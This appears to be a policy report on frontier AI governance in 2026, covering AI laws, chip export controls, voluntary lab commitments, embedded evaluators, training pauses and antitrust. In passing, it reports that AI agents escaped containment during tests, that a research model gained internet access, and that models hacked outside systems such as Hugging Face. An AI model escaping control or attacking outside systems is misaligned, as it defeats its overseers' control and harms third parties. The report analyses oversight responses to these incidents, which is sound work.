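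The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The Commission's resources are also limited. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* finding that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, that is roughly one person for every two models above the threshold.

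California's law, SB 53, did even less. At a hearing on 10 August, a state Office of Emergency Services official said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. He meant the law's definition of a serious incident, not its compute threshold. The reporting rules cover a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the hack. OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

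Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a training cost of $100 million. It would have improved on the later law through stronger duties, such as annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, rather than through a better way of choosing companies.

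In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, stronger rules on outside verification, shutdown and incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but agree that California must make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. The law can gather little of that evidence if the most informative incidents of its first year fall outside its definition of a reportable incident.

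### Which firms the rules reached

The frontier firms OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed the EU's training-compute threshold by mid-2025. The threshold also covered companies such as Aramco that nobody expects to build the most dangerous model. This is tolerable in a first filter if the regulator has enough staff to concentrate on the frontier firms.

The American threshold is a worse fit. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, SB 53's main duties applied to two companies, one of which was not at the frontier. GPT-4.5 qualifies only if the higher estimate of its training compute is right. Companies know their own totals, so the law may apply more widely than outsiders can establish. Anthropic, for example, has published a framework for complying with SB 53. But most of its 2026 models took less than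 10²⁶ FLOP, so California's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to them, even though the law was plainly meant to cover Anthropic.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the rules' main weakness in 2026 was their treatment of research and testing rather than the size of the threshold. Lawmakers had mostly left those activities alone because they assumed harm would come from released products. This held back officials in Brussels and Sacramento, even though they knew exactly which companies' agents had escaped.

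The thresholds work much less well for the followers. Despite its cyber skills, GLM-5.3 is probably below the EU threshold and certainly far below the American one in pretraining compute. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would also have exempted the company from SB 53's main duties. The AI Office could designate GLM-5.3 as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and then set conditions for offering it in Europe. To influence the release itself, the office would have had to evaluate the model and persuade Z.ai to wait, all within the two weeks between the announcement and the publication of the weights.

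## Controls on advanced chips

American officials can't make Z.ai test a model before releasing it, but they can try to limit the chips Z.ai trains it on. Officials can therefore use chip controls to put pressure on Chinese developers without having legal authority over them. The controls work only if powerful AI takes a lot of chips and governments can decide who gets them.

### Where the supply chain narrows

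ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are the best-known bottlenecks in the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, is another, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judges that governments could track new chips from so few factories much more easily than they could find chips already sold.

Most of these bottlenecks are outside the United States. But under the *foreign direct product rule*, American export law also covers goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology. This lets the United States restrict chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Chinese designers also have trouble getting TSMC to make chips for them, because a factory must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise.

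Export controls take effect gradually because they don't remove the chips a country already has. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a country that gained no chips that year would have kept all its computing power but lost about two-thirds of its share of the world total.

A chip shortage limits large-scale use more than it limits any one training run. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, pretraining Kimi K3 would take about 4,200 H100s for three months. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is enough in principle for 19 such runs at once. To prevent even one such run, Washington would have to keep almost all modern AI chips out of China, which it has never come close to doing.

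Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, and they need many more chips to serve customers. A laboratory with 10,000 chips can train a good model, but it can't test as many ideas beforehand or serve as many people afterwards. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it didn't have enough chips to serve them.

### Ways round the controls

The simplest way around a ban is to buy chips before it takes effect. Stockpiled chips keep working, though newer ones do more computation with the same electricity.

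Developers can also buy the best chips the rules still allow. The 2022 limits applied only to chips that were very fast and also had very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections. DeepSeek used H800s for V3, and it used 512 of them for R1, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet tighter limits.

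Smugglers send banned chips through companies in third countries. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

Chinese companies also rent computing power from Megaspeed. Renting requires no smuggling, because export law mainly covers the movement of goods, and a company in Shanghai that rents a server in Malaysia doesn't import anything.

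China can make its own chips. Its factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they print fine circuits in more steps on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. The finished chips also use more power for the same work.

### The rules since October 2022

US policy has generally become stricter, but with some sharp reversals.

| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most relevant AI chips and of chipmaking equipment |
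| October 2023 | Rewrites the limits to include the H800 |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20 |
| May 2025 | Announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Begins to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
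| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes the reversal on the H20, which took only three months. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have divided the world into tiers with different access to chips and controlled some model weights. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, but took 18 months to formally rescind it. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts still applied.

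One dispute was over whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's latest chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they could not. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that administration officials denied there had ever been a gap in the rules.

The US has also tried controlling models directly. In June 2026 it briefly put export controls on closed American models, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* recounts.

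### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter of advanced AI chips to any country needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries, wherever they are.

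"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With 760 H100s, a developer would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek V3's training run, but more than 14 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit therefore prevents frontier training in a single rented data centre but still allows a good deal of research.

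The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to operate as one. A developer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. Chips spread across providers are hard to combine for one training run but work well for experiments or serving customers.

Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals are contestable, so some operators may dispute that they broke any law.

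The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delay in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

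### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing refused

The United States was approving direct sales of the H200 to China while it was closing the rental route. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and is far better than the H20. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The arrangement includes a 25% tariff, which the US government can collect because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

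By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approved chips would provide more than ten times the computing power of the Inner Mongolian site. Tencent alone was allowed 150,000. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

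Despite the approvals, a US official told Congress in July that exports had so far been minimal. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, began allowing limited imports in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, so Nvidia probably hadn't counted most of the waiting chips as sales.

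Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. That is enough for two training runs the size of K3's at once, but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of people. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would roughly match everything SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

As of early December, the United States had approved many more H200s for Chinese companies than China's government would let into the country. Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. The new remote-access rule may also make it harder for Chinese companies to use the chips that Beijing wants kept abroad, unless existing licences already allow that use.

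### The gap in computing power

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap in hardware between the United States and China. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% was divided among China, Europe, the Gulf states and smaller American firms, so China's share was probably well below that. Chinese companies also rented compute, so they used somewhat more than they owned.

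*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders say a compute deficit leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. If training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, a two-year lag means a sixteenfold difference in compute. The founders have some reason to exaggerate, because they want more chips and more help from Beijing. But a shortage is consistent with Moonshot's trouble serving K3 and with the millions of chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell.

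It is less clear how much of the gap the controls caused. China's leading AI firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists both limited capital and limited compute as constraints on them. Still, the 3.4 million chips in the applications would cost about $100 billion at $30,000 each. Applications aren't firm orders, but they suggest that Chinese-owned companies would have spent much more on American chips if both governments had let them.

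Beijing's refusal of the H200s complicates this argument. If Chinese officials thought the shortage was crippling the country's AI industry, they would presumably let 600,000 good chips in. Either the shortage hurts less than the founders say, or officials accept the harm in order to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. If the second explanation is right, the controls may be harming Chinese AI now while helping to create Nvidia's future competitors.

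### The lead that shrank anyway

Critics judge the controls by China's best models. In 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that people measured the lead in months after DeepSeek R1 and in weeks after Kimi K3. Most measures show a lead longer than a few weeks, but it shrank while the controls were in force.

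In a CSIS analysis, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Just Security goes further, describing the strategy of controlling access to key technologies as increasingly "designed for a world that no longer exists."

Strong Chinese models are weaker evidence against the controls than they seem. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules, so its success mainly shows that those rules had a loophole. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on American models' answers, which chip rules can't prevent. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to this kind of extraction. Nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought all the chips it wanted.

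Critics also argue that chip scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, as Hwang predicted in 2018. Scarcity may have influenced what they worked on, such as DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow connections between chips. But the efficiency gain that Moonshot reported for K3 did not exceed the industry's usual rate of improvement.

The argument that chip scarcity encouraged open release is stronger. A company without enough chips to serve the world can publish its weights and let customers run the model on their own hardware. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints, one that also gives Chinese chipmakers popular models to optimise their products for. If they are right, chip controls meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of China helped make more of those capabilities publicly available.

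Motives other than chip scarcity may have been enough to lead Chinese firms to release their models openly. Meta openly released its Llama models while it had plenty of chips. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, which aimed to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) leaves open whether China chose its strategy or adopted it out of necessity. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to review frontier models for security before release and keep the most sensitive ones in China, so open release could decline even if chips remain scarce.

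So far, the controls have probably limited how many people Chinese firms can serve and how many experiments they can run. Chinese firms have still trained models only months behind the frontier, and no realistic tightening of the controls would prevent this, because training such a model takes only a few thousand chips.

### Inventing better methods with few chips

Chip controls might still slow China by making it harder to invent efficient methods. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by examining how much hardware past inventions had needed.

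Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough information. Then he counted how many innovations would have fit under various limits.

The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all their experiments, which they ran on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 30% of top speed could repeat those experiments in under five hours. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, took almost no computation to develop but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to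 check them.

About half of the innovations would have been possible if no project could use more compute than OpenAI spent training GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have much more hardware than that.

But these requirements are rising quickly. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of computation, the total computation used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Limits at that level might slow research, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

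The study counts innovations but doesn't measure their value. If the half that needed more hardware brought most of the improvement, the limits would have hurt far more than the count suggests. Papers also leave out failed experiments, and a method that works in a small test may need a much larger one before anyone trusts it. Larger tests matter particularly for the methods Davidson discusses, which look unimpressive in small runs. The study also excludes the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything after pretraining.

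Some biases go the other way. Researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, and under a strict cap they might have made the same discoveries with smaller experiments. The result is therefore more convincing for Chinese companies with thousands of chips than for a group limited to eight.

### When small clusters start to matter

*The Closing Window* considers a more ambitious use of chip controls. Barnett asks whether governments could still stop the development of more advanced AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. The plan he examines would ban training above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres, and let countries verify one another's compliance.

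The ban has to apply to training because dangerous models would be hard to contain once trained. Running them would take far fewer chips than training them, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model that fits on an ordinary hard drive.

As methods improve, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips as well as lower the threshold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 43,000 H100s for three months. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time until N chips are enough is:

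years = ln(43,000 ÷ N) ÷ ln(g)

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table also includes Epoch AI's best guess of 10.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 760 H100s are enough | Until 8 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

These dates are illustrative, because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take, and the fastest rates may not last for years. But the United States now lets a Chinese company rent roughly 760 H100s in one data centre without a licence, and eight H100s fit in a single server. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one gaming card were ever enough for such a model.

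Governments could lower the threshold more slowly if they also restricted research into better methods. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require such restrictions. He rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, but algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

He recommends that governments take five measures now, without yet halting anything:

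- Locate existing stocks of AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove where they are in order to work.
- Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that few factories can make advanced chips.
- Develop ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or just running one, robust enough to withstand tampering by a state.
- Require AI developers to report their capabilities, incidents and hardware, and protect whistleblowers.
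- Begin talks between the United States and China, perhaps by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

He advises acting early because nobody will know in advance how many untracked chips are too many. But the measures have drawbacks. A chip that must constantly prove its location could fail at a bad moment or give the American government a way to switch off a foreign customer's computers. These risks would give Beijing another reason to refuse American chips.

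Barnett also wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in large data centres where governments can find it. Washington's new rule discourages Chinese companies from renting on a large scale. An American cloud company can see who its Chinese customers are and cut them off, but it can't do either once they move to Huawei chips in China. Tighter controls on renting may therefore slow Chinese developers for a few years but leave Washington with less influence over them afterwards.

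## Commitments, inspections and pauses among leading labs

Washington can restrict chips without AI developers' consent, but developers can also restrain themselves by agreeing to test their models, admit inspectors or slow down. If the concentration premise is right, this should be easier for them than for most industries, because few firms have to agree.

### Small groups and outsiders

Economists use a simple model to study whether rivals will keep an agreement. Suppose n firms split a prize equally in each period for as long as they all comply. A firm that cheats takes the whole prize once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a firm values each period at δ times the one before, complying is worth (1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1. The firm therefore complies if:

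δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three firms will comply if δ, the weight each gives the next period's payoff relative to the current one's, is at least 0.67, but twenty firms need a δ of at least 0.95. A period is the time the other firms take to notice cheating and respond. Inspections shorten it, which brings δ closer to 1 and makes cheating less attractive.

Now add a capable outsider that never signed. If it has a probability p of overtaking the group in each period and ending its gains, the condition becomes:

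δ × (1 − p) ≥ 1 − 1/n

With δ at 0.9, three firms can tolerate a 26% chance of being overtaken in each period, five can tolerate only 11%, and ten can't tolerate any. These numbers are only illustrative, because AI companies don't split a fixed prize and a firm that fears a catastrophe has a reason to comply that a price-fixing firm lacks. But 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

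When a small group of firms competes for the same researchers, a reputation for safety also helps with recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, Amodei says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This can influence OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic for staff, but it probably has little effect on a company in Beijing that would not have hired those recruits anyway.

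### Who has signed

Developers have made four main sets of promises since 2023. Seven American companies made the first at the White House in July 2023. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and protect their weights. *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more that joined that September, including Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI. Apple followed in 2024.

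| Agreement | Signatories or members | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4, later 6 | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Z.ai, later MiniMax and 01.AI |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | None |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on safety research and share information. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is the closest thing to the small group of firms assumed in the premise, and its members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats.

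The Seoul commitments reached furthest. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Several open-weight developers signed, including Meta, the French company Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and, later, MiniMax. But of the four Chinese companies with the leading open-weight models of 2026, Z.ai had signed and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not.

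In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. Its promises about testing and transparency resemble the Western ones. Chinese developers are therefore willing to make such promises, but Chinese and Western developers have no common inspector and no way to check on each other.

The newest and shortest agreement is a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu summarises its terms as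 telling the companies to police themselves.

### Whether signatories kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score the public disclosures of the 16 companies that signed the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The study measured what outsiders could confirm, which is most of the value of a voluntary promise, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero.

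Compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025. All were among the 20 signatories, and none was Chinese. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google faced no penalty, since the commitments don't provide for any.

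In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strongest promise that any developer had made, a unilateral commitment in its 2023 policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. *Time* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

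The change fits the simple model well. Anthropic had promised to comply whatever the others did, and it withdrew the promise once it believed the others would carry on. The new condition is also awkward because, if two companies each think the other may be ahead, neither has to stop.

### Inspectors inside the companies

The arrangements of autumn 2026 went further than the earlier promises, because outsiders could check some of them. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the access an employee has, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

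Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes what such evaluators might track: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can't see any of these in satellite photographs or released models. METR published an assessment of the first in November. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, considers that assessment substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. Whether or not that is right, the public learned about a frontier developer's internal research months before they could have inferred the same information from products.

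In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Outside inspectors could have been useful at OpenAI earlier in the year, because they can publish their concerns, while employees have to rely on the company to act. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

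The comparison with bank examiners is still too generous, because examiners have legal powers and banks can't ask them to leave. METR, a small non-profit, is also in both companies, which makes it one of the main checks on two of the three frontier developers. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that part of the plan despite disagreeing with much of the rest.

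### Pauses that companies took alone

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, which include cutting frontier training off from the live internet and adding a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

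Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

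Companies will sometimes slow down without an agreement, even after Anthropic had dropped its promise to do so. However, each of these pauses was shorter than the usual gap between the leaders. A company can pause for six weeks without expecting to lose its position, and none has yet paused long enough to lose it. The company also decides when a voluntary pause ends.

### What six weeks buys

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the project's model of AI takeoff, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In the model, most of that research continues when one pretraining run is delayed, because researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods with help from existing AI systems.

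A six-week delay to a new model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of research. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one, or if every later training run also slipped by six weeks. Lifland thinks the project's figure is slightly too low.

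Anthropic also adopted a *waiting period*, which works on the loop directly. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into better models. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same takeoff model on these periods. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

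| Measure | Lifland: delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

A 14-day wait adds up to more lost time than a single six-week delay because it applies to each new AI model. The two sets of results are consistent, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which is probably stricter than a company would be in practice.

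In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would fall far short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, and a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

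The estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth far more than two or three days of slower progress. Waiting periods also give the company practice at holding back a finished model, which it has rarely had to do.

### Limits that everyone could adopt

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more formal approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits over time, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems unfair to the idea but a reasonable description of the document, which leaves the limits and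 safeguards to be specified later.

About a week earlier, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that each company commit not to push its pretraining loss, or the equivalent measure *perplexity*, below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The suggestion has practical advantages because a developer can forecast loss before training, and every company could be tested on the same text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

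Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, that companies could game it, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Gaming it could be as easy as making a model slightly less confident in every prediction, which would raise the loss without removing any knowledge.

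Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much progress a cap would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If leading closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap would cut their progress from about 14 points a year to about seven. The reduction could easily be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

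Two competitors published numbers that they had commercial reasons to hide, and argued in public about how to limit themselves. This is easier with two or three companies than with twenty, but it is still far from an agreement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals, and predicts that the company will soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on how to pace themselves.

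### The antitrust problem

The features that make an agreement among three companies easy to reach also make it look like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to release weaker products or delay releases could violate it. Good intentions are a poor defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The Court rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

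In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. On the public facts, the case looks weak. Courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar statements by several executives are not enough on their own. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But the suit could still make company lawyers nervous about safety meetings, and a detailed pacing agreement would give any later plaintiffs better evidence.

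Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, since companies can share security warnings or test methods without agreeing to hold back products. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for inspections and incident reports. A joint pause is riskier, because a regulator's guidance doesn't prevent customers from suing.

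The proposals partly avoid the problem. Each company could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, though a promise to stop only if rivals stop would look more like an agreement. Amodei's preferred solution, a law that applies to every frontier developer, would remove most of the legal risk, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with one another.

### Whether agreements protect the incumbents

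Critics also worry that safety agreements let the leading firms protect their position. Leaders that write the rules can choose tests they already pass and require paperwork that a start-up can't afford. They can also present free, open-weight competitors as dangerous. OpenAI's own proposal credits competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power.

The usual reply is that limits at the frontier restrict the leaders most. A cap on capability, or a pause in the largest training runs, leaves a company six months behind free to catch up, which no cartel would want. Duties that apply only above a high revenue or spending threshold also exempt small entrants.

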